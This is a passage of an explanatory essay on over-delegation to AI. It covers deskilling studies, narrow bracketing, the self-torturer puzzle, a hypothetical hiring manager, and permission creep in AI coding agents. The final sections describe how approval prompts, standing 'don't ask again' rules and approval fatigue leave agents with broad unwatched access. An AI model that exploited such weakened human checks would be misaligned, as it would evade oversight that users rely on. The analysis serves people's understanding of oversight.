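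Other evidence points the opposite way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills, and concludes that nobody yet knows whether generative AI will differ. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, cite a comparison of courses at a large American university that found no significant effect of ChatGPT's arrival on grades. Grades are an imprecise measure of unaided skill, however, because they include homework that students can do with AI. Kewenig and colleagues also warn that journals may favor striking results and that the studies' methods differ too much to support a single conclusion about AI and learning.

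Researchers sometimes infer a decline in skill from a rise in AI use. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people's problem-solving three times and found that the share who regarded AI as a tool for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. It presents the increase as a further sign of deskilling. But people may have been responding to better AI models, and someone can use AI every day without getting worse at working unaided.

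### Uses of AI that preserved learning

What people ask AI to do seems to matter more than whether they use it. In the second fractions trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had mostly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the people without AI. The groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, so asking for hints seems to do less harm than asking for answers.

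Those figures may partly reflect who chose to use the AI, and how. A further 12% of the AI group said they had not used it, and they solved 89%, well above the 77% for the group that never had it. Both of these groups worked unaided, so the AI cannot explain much of the gap. More likely, people who ignore an offer of answers are unusually motivated. People who ask for hints may also be more motivated than average, and Liu and colleagues say that this comparison does not establish cause and effect.

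Other trials varied the kind of assistance more directly. In an experiment described by Kewenig and colleagues, people who saw high-quality AI-written examples while practicing cover letters put in less effort during practice, yet later wrote better letters without help than people who had used web search or received personal feedback from human editors. This result fits poorly with the idea that struggle produces learning, though studying a good example may work better for letters than for mathematics. In another experiment, students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a chatbot gained no immediate advantage but improved most on a later task without it. Programmers and students who handed whole tasks to AI lost conceptual understanding, while some who used it in other ways kept theirs. According to Caosun and Aral, however, even the participants who stayed mentally engaged in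 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's programming study learned less than those with no AI.

Kewenig and colleagues tested a writing assistant that asked people to set goals and break the task into steps before it produced a draft. The 297 office workers and other professionals each wrote two short documents with AI, and a random half had this support for the first document only. That half wrote better first documents and kept their advantage in the second. Three days later, they also remembered more about the topics. The trial shows that people can learn to work better with AI, but it did not measure how well they would have written alone, because everyone used AI for both documents.

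The group with extra support also rated the AI as less helpful and more tiring to use. If people choose tools by melioration, someone who tried two assistants for an afternoon each would probably pick the one that simply writes the draft, even though the other did them more good.

### The study nobody has done

No study yet covers the whole loop, in which relying on AI erodes skill and the loss of skill leads to more reliance. Trials have tested whether reliance lowers later unaided performance, mostly over minutes or weeks. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether people who lose skill then delegate more. To study both effects, researchers would need to follow reliance and skill in the same people for years, and Jolakoski and colleagues know of no such record.

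Huang and Vishnoi say that, to test the model, researchers would need to record the share of tasks each person delegated in each period and how well the AI did on similar tasks. They would also need to have people do randomly chosen tasks without AI, because people who choose for themselves may keep only the tasks they find easiest. If the model is right, people who start on opposite sides of the boundary should drift apart, and requiring some independent work early on should change where those near it end up. If early reliance on AI made no difference to later skill among people who started out equally able, that would be strong evidence against the model.

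Ordinary workplace records can't replace such a study because they show the quality of finished work. In Huang and Vishnoi's example, that quality stays higher than on the first day even as the person's skill falls to zero.

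## Paired gambles and choices judged one at a time

The learners in Huang and Vishnoi's model and most players of the money machine go wrong partly because they cannot see how their choices change later results. People can also reach a poor total with every consequence printed in front of them. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at once, and to examine both before answering. One decision offered a gain:

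- A: a sure gain of $240
- B: a 25% chance of winning $1,000 and a 75% chance of winning nothing

The other involved a loss:

- C: a sure loss of $750
- D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and a 25% chance of losing nothing

Most students chose A (84%) and D (87%), and 73% chose both. Only 3% chose B and C, the pair with the better combined payoffs.

| Combination | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance |
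|---|---|---|
| A and D | win $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | win $250 | lose $750 |

The odds are the same, and choosing B and C comes out $10 ahead in both columns. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 people the gambles combined in this way, all of them chose B and C.

The $10 is lost because B and D are the same gamble, except that every outcome of D is $1,000 lower. B is worth $250 on average, so a person who takes the sure $240 pays $10 to avoid the gamble. Choosing D then exposes them to it anyway. Tversky and Kahneman explained the pattern by a tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to accept it when choosing between losses. Either tendency may be reasonable by itself, but together they cost the person $10 without reducing the risk.

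The pattern persisted with real money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 126 other people a version with amounts one-fiftieth the size and let one in ten play for the payoffs. Of the 126, 60% still chose A and D, and 6% chose B and C.

This is a different mistake from melioration. The students only had to add two numbers, because they could see all the payoffs and choosing A did not change the odds or prizes of D.

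### How many people fail to add up

In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) gave the mistake its usual name, narrow bracketing. People bracket narrowly when they decide each of several linked choices without combining their consequences, and broadly when they assess all the consequences together. The three researchers reviewed studies of many kinds of decision and concluded that people often bracket narrowly even when they could easily bracket broadly.

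The share of people who choose the inferior pair varies between experiments. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the paired gambles in London for real stakes of up to £10, and 28% of participants chose the inferior pair. With imaginary stakes a hundred times larger, 54% did. In a survey of the American public, also with large imaginary stakes, 66% did. Education made no significant difference. Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model to the survey answers and estimated that about 89% of people bracket narrowly, though the model assumes that everyone has the same taste for risk.

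They also proved that the trap doesn't depend on Tversky and Kahneman's particular numbers. Suppose a person would pay more to avoid a gamble than to avoid the same gamble with a fixed sum added to every outcome. If that person brackets narrowly, two independent choices can be constructed in which they lose the difference between those two payments. The only exceptions are people whose attitude to risk never changes when a fixed sum is added to every outcome.

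Choosing A and D in these gambles shows that someone did not bracket broadly, but other answers give little evidence either way. A person who enjoys risk might choose B and D whether or not they had combined the decisions. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed experiments that could test for both narrow and broad bracketing. They gave people the same choice by itself and as one part of a larger decision. A narrow bracketer should choose the same way both times, while a broad bracketer should care only about which totals are available, however the experimenters divide them up.

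One of the experiments had people buy imaginary apples and oranges in two shops. They were paid 0.4(√*a* + √*o*)² dollars for a total of *a* apples and *o* oranges, a formula that rewards having plenty of both. Participants had a table of payments, so they did not need to calculate them. In one round they had 8 tokens for the first shop, where apples cost 2 tokens and oranges 1, and 24 tokens for the second, where both cost 2. Someone who chooses the best combination in each shop without considering the other buys 1 apple and 6 oranges in the first and 6 of each in the second, which pays $14.93. The best overall plan is to buy 8 oranges in the first shop and 10 apples and 2 oranges in the second, which pays $16.

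Across this experiment and two others where people divided tokens between risky assets or between two strangers, 40–43% of participants behaved consistently with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. After adjusting for the fact that some patterns are easier to fit by luck than others, Ellis and Freeman classed 74% as narrow bracketers, 13% as broad and 6% as in between. They took the small number in between as a sign that narrow bracketing is more like a rule of thumb than a mild bias everybody has to some degree.

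The experiment closest to delegation is about how much work to accept. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, paid online workers to decode strings of letters. Some chose between 15 strings for $6 in total and 30 strings for a larger total. Others faced the same choice, described as whether to do 15 more strings for extra pay on top of a required 15. In one comparison, people who saw the totals wanted an average of $2.88 more for the larger workload, while people who saw only the extra work wanted $2.07. The second figure is closer to the $2.31 wanted by a group with no required work. People who saw only the extra work seem to have priced it as if they would not already have decoded 15 strings.

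### Twenty tasks

None of these experiments involved handing tasks to AI, so this example is an analogy with invented numbers. An office worker has 20 weekly tasks that AI could do. Handing over each one saves 20 minutes a week, before any extra checking caused by handing over others. The outputs have to agree with one another, since a letter to a customer must match the invoice and the delivery schedule. Each new task therefore needs 1.5 minutes of checking for every task already handed over, and adds 1.5 minutes to the checking of each earlier task.

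If the worker counts only the time spent on the new task, handing over the eighth task seems to save 9.5 minutes, because checking it against the seven before it takes 10.5 minutes. But handing it over also adds 10.5 minutes to the checking of those seven, so the worker loses a minute overall.

| Tasks handed over | Minutes the latest task seems to save | Minutes it really adds to the total | Total minutes saved |
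|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 11 | 62 |
| 7 | 11 | 2 | 77 |
| 8 | 9.5 | −1 | 76 |
| 11 | 5 | −10 | 55 |
| 14 | 0.5 | −19 | 7 |

The worker stops at 14 tasks because a fifteenth would save 20 minutes but need 21 minutes of its own checking. The apparent savings add up to 143.5 minutes a week, but the true figure is 7. Every pair of tasks adds 3 minutes of checking, and 14 tasks make 91 pairs, so checking takes up 273 of the 280 minutes saved. With *n* tasks the saving is 20*n* − 1.5*n*(*n* − 1) minutes, which is largest at 7 tasks. The worker's delegation level is 70%, but the best level is 35%, which would save eleven times as much.

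A worker who did not know that new tasks slow down the checking of old ones would also stop at 14. For that worker the extra checking is an internality, and learning about it would correct the mistake. More information about each task would not help the narrow bracketer, who may already know the 3-minute rule and could still make the mistake in a single sitting by ticking 14 boxes on a form.

The problem also depends on the tasks affecting one another. If they didn't, judging them separately would be right, and the worker should hand over all 20 and save 400 minutes. Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove more generally that broad and narrow bracketing always lead to the same choices only when the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts.

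### When the figure for one task is wrong

So far the worker's 20 minutes has been assumed correct. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* gives reason to doubt such figures. In the study, 401 American adults forecast how long 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists and summarizing an article, would take alone and with AI. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o.

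People expected AI to save them an average of 68 seconds per task, but there was no overall difference in time. Tasks done with AI took 58 seconds longer than forecast, while forecasts for working alone were accurate to within three seconds on average. The largest forecasting error was on a logic problem, where people expected AI to save them more than two minutes but took nearly two minutes longer with it, because GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow.

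People who used AI rated the work 0.6 points less effortful on a seven-point scale, which fits the researchers' explanation that easier tasks feel shorter. That explanation is plausible but untested, because the study didn't ask anyone how long a task had felt, and most of the forecasts came from people who weren't timed. The results may not carry over to longer work or newer models, and even in this study AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks.

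Misjudging a single task is a separate error from failing to add up, and the two can compound. Suppose each of the office worker's tasks saves 15 minutes instead of 20. A worker who still believes the saving is 20 minutes but adds everything up will hand over 7 tasks and save 42 minutes a week, 3 short of the best possible 45. A worker who makes both errors will hand over 14 and lose 63 minutes a week. Less effort is also a benefit, so a worker might sensibly accept some loss of time for an easier week, but that justifies handing over 14 tasks only if the worker knows how much time that loses.

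### Is it sensible to judge choices singly?

Combining choices takes thought, and a person who tried to combine all of them would never get anything done. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that people are sometimes justified in acting on the most readily available frame, because looking for others takes effort. They also thought that people needed computational aids to combine choices in complex practical problems, such as choosing investments.

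Fallucchi and Kaufmann reply that effort cannot explain their results, because their workers only had to notice that 15 and 15 make 30 and do one similar sum with the pay. This is convincing for their experiment and for the paired gambles, but less so for an office. Twenty tasks form 190 pairs, each of which might need a different amount of checking, and there are more than a million ways to choose which tasks to hand over, too many to be worth working through. But the worker could time all the checking in a week with 7 tasks handed over and again in a week with 14.

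Narrow brackets can also help people keep their resolutions. Read and colleagues argue that narrower bracketing sometimes leads to better decisions, and Tversky and Kahneman note that people commonly frame their own choices in ways that help with self-control. Someone who wants to stay in practice at writing might decide to draft one report a week without AI. Drafting four a month would give about the same practice, but the writer could put off all four until the last week and then run out of time. The weekly rule prevents this, but it works only if the writer chose a sensible number, which required looking at the whole month.

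### What widens the bracket

The most reliable way to avoid choosing an inferior pair of gambles is to have someone else add up the combined outcomes. When Rabin and Weizsäcker offered the four combinations of the paired gambles as a single choice, the share choosing the inferior pair fell from 28% to zero in the laboratory and from 66% to 6% in the survey. The method worked less well for another pair of gambles, in which the inferior combination was worth $50 less on average. After seeing the totals, 29% of people still chose it, down from about 50%. Rabin and Weizsäcker admitted that they had no good explanation.

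Ellis and Freeman describe an experiment in which people invested less in a risky asset when they decided and saw returns one round at a time than when they committed for three rounds at once. People who see each round separately also see more of the individual losses.

Gentler prompts have had little effect. Tversky and Kahneman told people to examine both decisions before choosing, and 73% still chose the worse pair. Fallucchi and Kaufmann described the extra decoding work as coming "after" the required 15 strings, hoping to remind people that they would be tired by then. In one setting this raised the average pay people wanted from $2.70 to $2.96, and the differences were at best marginally significant.

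The office worker's equivalent of the combined gambles would be a screen showing that delegating 7 tasks saves 77 minutes and delegating 14 saves 7 minutes. An experimenter can print such a table because the payoffs of a gamble are known in advance, but in an office somebody would first have to measure how long the checking takes.

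## The self-torturer and steps too small to notice

The office worker could find the right number of tasks to delegate by timing the checking, but Warren Quinn described a case in which a person has every measurement she could want and still has no obvious place to stop. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), he imagined someone wearing a device that constantly passes an electric current through her body. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2006) calls her Alice. The device has a dial with 1,001 settings, from 0, which is painless, to 1,000, which is agony. Alice may first try out the settings for as long as she likes. She can tell distant settings apart, but she feels no difference between neighboring ones.

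The dial then goes back to 0. Once a week Alice may turn it up one setting, and she receives $10,000 each time she does. She can never turn it down, and she will wear the device for the rest of her life.

In the first week, turning the dial brings her $10,000 and no discomfort she can feel. The same is true every week after that. If she takes the better option each time, she reaches setting 1,000 after about 19 years, with $10 million and a pain so bad that she would give back all the money to return to 0.

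Her preferences are circular. She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1 and so on up to 1,000, but she prefers 0 to 1,000. This is irrational under standard theories of rational choice, in which preferences must be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Quinn thought this view missed something, since most people would share each of Alice's preferences. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he added that most people are like her in one way or another. One more bite of food won't change how a person looks, but very many bites will.

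### Why this is not melioration

When all the effects are counted, one press of the tempting button in the Harvard game causes a loss, whereas one turn of Alice's dial gains her $10,000 and causes no loss that she can feel. She need not misjudge any single step. She can also add up the whole series, see that it ends in disaster, and still not know from the total which week to refuse, so narrow bracketing doesn't explain her problem either.

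Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, illustrate this with a forgetful version of the self-torturer. Each week he has no memory of the earlier offers, believes that his pain comes from an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. It seems reasonable for him to accept every time, even though he ends up in agony. Alice, who remembers everything, would seem foolish to do the same. Since they face the same choice each week, her mistake must lie in how she handles the series.

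The puzzle resembles the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Repeating that step leads to the false conclusion that five grains make a heap. An intrapersonal sorites is a similar series of choices by one person, in which each choice is too small to matter but together they make a large difference.

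### Can every step be harmless?

In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy denied that every step is harmless. Suppose Alice describes her pain many times at each setting during the trial period, then counts how often she used each description. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's example, she calls one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" the rest of the time, but calls the next setting "slightly painful" 96% of the time. She could never feel that difference by going from one setting to the other, but her records are evidence that the second setting hurts more on average. At some point, the argument goes, another $10,000 no longer makes up for the extra pain she should expect.

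Voorhoeve and Binmore show that at least one step must make a difference to how Alice feels. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, setting 1 would be as painless as setting 0, setting 2 as painless as setting 1, and so on up to setting 1,000. They compare her to a meter that displays only whole kilovolts. Most small increases in voltage don't change the display, but one of them will move it from 0 to 1.

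Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that Alice could tell at least some neighboring settings apart by comparing them with a third. They reply that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how often she would choose a certain word on other occasions. They also point out that the puzzle remains even if every step adds slight pain. Accepting a barely noticeable increase in pain for a large sum still looks like a good trade, and most people would refuse lifelong agony for any amount of money.

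Voorhoeve and Binmore's explanation for this second version is that when two options differ in two respects and are close in one of them, people often ignore that one and decide by the other. Suppose Alice has $100,000 at setting 10 and feels slight discomfort 18% of the time, while at setting 11 she would have $110,000 and feel it 19% of the time. The difference in discomfort seems negligible to her, so she chooses setting 11 for the extra money. She decides the same way at every step and never takes the pain into account.

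They illustrate the shortcut with job applicants, adapting an example by Amos Tversky. Three applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer who ignores one-point differences will choose the first applicant over the second and the second over the third, because each has more experience. But the third scores two points higher than the first for intelligence, which this employer considers more important, so the employer chooses the third over the first. In experiments, Tversky got people to choose in circles like this, and when he told them, they typically agreed they had made a mistake.

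As a remedy, Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest comparing each setting with a distant one. Alice could ask what payment at setting 0 would be as good for her as moving to setting 11 and taking the money that comes with it. If the answer is $60,000 and she would pay $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749, then 11 is better than 749. Once every setting has a dollar value, her preferences can't be circular.

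Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that Alice is misusing a shortcut, because a shortcut can give a wrong answer only if there is a correct one, and they see no independent fact about how much money makes up for how much pain. But the remedy relies only on Alice's own judgments about settings that are far apart, which people tend to make consistently, so it doesn't need such a fact. A more practical limitation is that these judgments are rough. Alice may be sure that 11 is better than 749 and have no idea whether 40 is better than 41, so the method is likely to give her a range of good settings rather than a single best one.

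### Goals without a finishing line

Tenenbaum and Raffman think nobody should expect more than a range. On their account, Alice has two vague goals, to make enough money and to live a life relatively free of pain. They compare this to writing a book. An author who stops reading the newspaper and goes back to work could have read one more article and still finished the book. The same is true of every other article, but an author who always reads one more will never finish the book.

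They argue that a vague goal sets a requirement for the whole period and gives permission at each moment. Alice must stop somewhere before the pain becomes unacceptable, but she may stop at any of many settings, even though one more turn would look better each time. If she goes too far, she has acted irrationally over the whole series, although no single turn was irrational.

This account fits how people think about one-off offers. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain and is offered $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen it by an amount he can't detect. Surely he should accept. But if there is an exact setting beyond which the money stops being worth the pain, someone already in that much pain should refuse even a one-off offer.

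Tenenbaum and Raffman's other example is a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If every cigarette is equally enjoyable, the choice is the same each time, so standard theory seems to allow only smoking at every opportunity or never smoking. They think it is perfectly sensible to smoke a few and then quit. A defender of the standard theory could say that the first few cigarettes are usually worth more than the rest. That is often true, but it changes the example. Delegating to AI can have the same structure. If each unchecked decision has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, a person might reasonably accept the risk on any one occasion, but over 1,000 decisions the chance of at least one serious harm is 63%.

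The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that the goals in these examples are graded, not vague. Someone writing a book wants it to be better rather than worse, and does not aim at a vague level of "good enough". On that view, each hour of work matters a little, and so does each increase in pain.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson (2016) builds a model in which Alice can achieve her aims to varying degrees. Each setting adds 5 units of benefit from money and increases the harm from pain by about a third. The numbers are arbitrary, but the model illustrates how small steps can add up to a loss.

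| Setting where Alice stops | Benefit from money | Harm from pain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 8 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 12 | 60 | 31 | 29 |
| 15 | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| 16 | 80 | 97 | −17 |

The best setting here is 10. A real person's preferences are less exact, so in Elson's view the peak is a blurred zone in which no setting is definitely better than the others. Most philosophers who study the heap paradox think that some grain makes the difference, even if it is indeterminate or unknowable which one. Elson likewise says that some turn of the dial is not worth taking, even if it is indeterminate or unknowable which. Alice should simply pick a setting in the zone.

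The table also shows that she doesn't need to be very precise, because stopping anywhere from 8 to 12 gets her about nine-tenths of the best possible result. She loses 12 units by stopping five settings too early and 31 by stopping five too late. With these numbers, someone unsure where the peak is should stop early.

Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, objects that the puzzle is not a true sorites. In the paradox of the heap, people have no reason to call a pile of five grains a heap except the rule that one grain never matters. Alice doesn't depend on such a rule, because at each setting she can check that the next step brings money and no extra pain. This objection works only if the steps are painless. If small increases count, as they do in Elson's model, Alice would find at setting 12 that the added pain of the next step outweighs the money.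 Elson left truly imperceptible steps out of the model, and he admits that nobody has fully solved that version of the puzzle.

### A limit fixed in advance

Quinn's own answer was that Alice should choose a stopping point before she starts and keep to it, even if she would prefer to go further when she gets there. In standard theory, a rational person treats every moment as a fresh start. According to Asgeirsson, Quinn thought this had to give way to what he called a "quasi-deontological" element, by which an earlier decision can bind a later one.

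The philosopher Michael Bratman defended something similar. Suppose Alice planned to stop at setting 25 but wants to go on when she reaches it. She should ask what would happen if she dropped the plan. She would probably go all the way to the end and regret it, so she should keep to 25. Duncan MacIntosh proposed that she choose at random from the settings that are clearly safe.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object to both proposals. If Alice stops at 26, one step past her plan, she has more money and a level of pain that she accepts and can't distinguish from the one she planned. They ask why that would be irrational. They also see no reason to think that a rational person who passes 25 will go all the way to 1,000. People who take a break from writing a memo to browse the web usually stop in time to finish it, without having set a limit.

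That is a convincing reply to the claim that passing a limit is irrational in itself, but it is less convincing against setting a limit as a precaution. Some people don't finish the memo, and many smokers want to quit and fail, so knowing that the end is unacceptable isn't always enough to make a person stop before it. A limit also lets the person, or somebody else, see exactly when they have gone past it.

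### A manager with a dial

No study seems to have followed a series like this in the use of AI, so this example is hypothetical. A manager receives 200 applications for each vacancy and at first reads all of them, at five minutes each. The manager then starts using an AI system to rank them, and for the next vacancy lets it reject the lowest 1%, or two applications, unread. The manager raises the share by one percentage point with each new vacancy, which saves another ten minutes.

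By the 99th vacancy, the AI rejects 198 people and the manager chooses between the remaining two. The manager's delegation level, the share of applications that the AI decides, has risen from 1% to 99%. Even if the manager would have refused this arrangement at the outset, wanting to decide who joins the team, it would be impossible to name the vacancy at which the manager lost control. Going from 40% to 41% meant leaving two more applications unread, both from people who were very unlikely to get the job. Resolving to "stop when it becomes too much" would not have helped the manager decide when to stop, because at each vacancy the latest step had changed almost nothing.

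The steps in real handovers to AI are often easier to notice than the self-torturer's. Letting the AI reject people whose applications nobody has read differs in kind from letting it rank them, and a manager could decide to stop at ranking. The puzzle applies better to gradual changes within one stage of a handover. A manager who insists on approving every rejection might spend a minute on each at first, then 50 seconds, then 40, without ever changing that rule.

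A step too small for the manager to notice may still have effects that show up in records, as Arntzenius and McCarthy argued about pain. Suppose that one in every 100 people the AI rejects deserved an interview. If a colleague reads ten rejected applications per vacancy, there is a 90% chance of finding no mistake in any one vacancy. After 50 vacancies, the colleague will have read 500 applications and can expect to have found about five mistakes. The manager could then compare error rates at different levels of delegation, though measuring the effect of a single percentage point of delegation would take many more applications.

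### Turning back

Alice can never turn the dial down, but a manager who has gone too far can lower the percentage in a minute. That removes the worst feature of her situation, but choosing where to stop is still difficult because the same reasoning works in reverse. Going from 90% to 89% means spending ten minutes reading two more applications that probably won't lead to a hire. Each small step back looks like a waste of time, so a manager who wants to return to 50% would do better to go there at once.

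Some of the effects are also harder to reverse than the setting. The rejected applicants may have found other jobs, and a colleague who used to help with the reading may have left. The manager may have become worse at judging applications after years of seeing only the AI's favorites, although the evidence on lost skill comes from other kinds of work. A manager who goes back to 50% may therefore do the job less well than when the setting first reached 50%.

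Alice's situation also stays the same for 19 years, but AI systems improve. A delegation level that is too high with one system may be reasonable with the next, so a limit the manager could never revise would be a mistake.

### Choosing the number

The philosophers disagree about why Alice should stop, but much of their advice to the manager would be compatible. Voorhoeve and Binmore would have the manager fill a few vacancies at 20%, 50% and 90% and compare those, rather than compare 41% with 40%. If 20% and 50% both seem acceptable and 90% doesn't, the manager has a rough range. Elson would have the manager pick any number in the zone where it is unclear which is best. Tenenbaum and Raffman would say the manager needs no number, as long as the manager stops in time. Quinn would want the manager to choose the number before the first vacancy and keep to it when the 51st comes along.

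Quinn's advice seems safest for a manager who is busy or has drifted before. A limit of 50% would be somewhat arbitrary, since nothing makes it better than 49% or 51%, but it would still be worth keeping. Any other number would be just as arbitrary, and having no limit would leave the manager open to drift. If Elson's table is a fair guide, a slightly wrong limit also does little harm.

The manager would still need a way to tell good reasons for raising the limit from bad ones. "One more point makes no difference" is a bad reason because it was just as true when the manager set the limit. A good reason would be evidence the manager didn't have then, such as a finding that a new system wrongly rejects half as many people. Even so, the manager should choose the new limit as before, by comparing levels that are far apart.

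## Access permissions granted to AI agents

The hiring manager had to open the settings to raise the AI's share of the decisions, but an AI agent can ask its user for the next increase. Most steps in an agent's work require access. An agent may need to read or change files, use an account with a password the user supplies, or run commands, which are typed instructions that let a program do almost anything its user can do on the computer.

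Users grant some of this access through settings they choose in advance and much of the rest through approval prompts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a typical case, a system for running scientific computing jobs in which the agent can present a proposed action and wait for a yes or no before it writes a file, runs a command or submits a job. Many agents also offer a "don't ask again" button, which creates a standing rule that allows similar actions. Auto-approval means that actions go ahead without anyone answering a prompt, either because such a rule covers them or because the user has turned the prompts off.

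In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the computer security principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access that the job requires. Permission creep is the gradual build-up of access rights beyond what the user first intended or now needs. It can happen even if every grant follows the principle when it is made, because the access remains after the job ends.

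### From one folder to a night alone

Suppose the owner of an online shop uses a coding agent to maintain the shop's website. On Monday the owner lets it read the website's folder to find out why a page loads slowly. It finds the cause, so the owner lets it edit the files. On Wednesday it asks to run a Python test, then another, and after a dozen prompts the owner clicks "don't ask again" for Python. The next week the owner gives it the password to the order database, because a bug in the checkout can't be fixed without it. A month later a redesign of the site looks likely to take all night, so the owner turns off the prompts and goes to bed.

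The agent can now change or delete customers' orders overnight with nobody watching. The owner would probably have refused this in the first week, and the redesign doesn't need the order database. Permission to run Python looked like the smallest step but was one of the largest, because a Python program can do nearly anything. The owner could have withdrawn the password in a minute once the bug was fixed, but was only prompted to grant more access, never to take any back.

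The delegation level changed too, even where the list of tasks stayed the same. If the agent takes 100 actions a day that need approval, an owner who has been answering every prompt goes from making 100 decisions a day to making none of them when the prompts are turned off.

### Small requests and large ones

One explanation for such a sequence is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people are more willing to grant a large request after granting a small one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated it in 1966 with two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, they telephoned 156 housewives. The large request was to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify household products. Of the women who had received no earlier call, 22% agreed.

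Three days earlier, a caller had asked another group to answer some questions about household soap, and had questioned those who agreed. In this group, 53% agreed to the two-hour visit. In a third group, the caller asked the women to take the survey but never asked the questions, and 33% later agreed to the visit. Among women who had only heard a description of the organization, 28% agreed.

In the second experiment, the large request was to put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide most of the front of the house for at least a week. Fewer than 20% of people agreed when this was the only request. Two weeks earlier, different researchers had asked other residents to display a three-inch safe-driving sign, and 76% of these residents agreed to the huge sign. They had asked others to display a small sign about keeping California beautiful, or to sign a petition on either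 subject, and about 47% of this group agreed to the huge sign.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the original paper, points out that these rates include everyone the researchers approached, whether or not they agreed to the small request. In the first experiment, only about two-thirds agreed to answer the soap questions, and nobody who refused later agreed to the visit, so the rate among those who answered must have been nearly 80%. The rate for everyone approached is still the fairer one, because people who agree to a soap survey may be more obliging to begin with.

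Later studies found a much weaker effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) pooled the research and found a correlation of only 0.17 under the best conditions, which would account for about 3% of the differences in compliance. The effect also required a prosocial topic, such as helping a charity. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a wider range of studies in which people did one good deed and then had the chance to do another. It found that the first deed reliably led to another only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, where the difference was 0.44 standard deviations.

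Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the household-products experiment. They found the effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013. They add that no study has matched the size of the original effect. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that making a small request first raised compliance in every version of their experiment except the one in which the same person made the large request immediately afterward.

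The usual explanation, self-perception theory, is that people who have agreed to a small request conclude that they are the sort of person who helps, and later act accordingly. This would explain why a petition about scenery made people readier to accept a sign about driving. A related idea is that people like to be consistent with what they did before. But self-perception theory predicts a larger effect when the first request takes more effort, and *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found no such relationship. The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski objected that people receive several requests a day and refuse some of them, so it is unclear why one request from a researcher should still shape their self-image when the next arrives.

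None of this carries over easily to AI agents. The shop owner is not doing the agent a favor, and the prompts come from the same source, often seconds apart. If Chartrand and colleagues are right, the effect is least likely under these conditions. It might play some part when a request comes weeks after the earlier ones, such as a request for the database password, but no study seems to have tested whether granting an agent a small permission makes people more willing to grant it a large one.

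### What users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

These rates don't prove carelessness, because a careful user would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to list files.

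By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules, like the shop owner's rule for Python, that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to that. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Few tasks can require unrestricted permission to run programs, so many of these users had granted more access than the principle of least privilege allows. The figures don't show how often people delete rules they no longer need.

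### Approval fatigue

People who see the same kind of prompt many times tend to stop paying close attention to it, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

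The testers had none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Low stakes might explain why so many testers missed the dangerous command even early on, but not why more missed it after more prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the increase comes from comparing different people. It is strong evidence of fatigue only if the command's position in the sequence was random.

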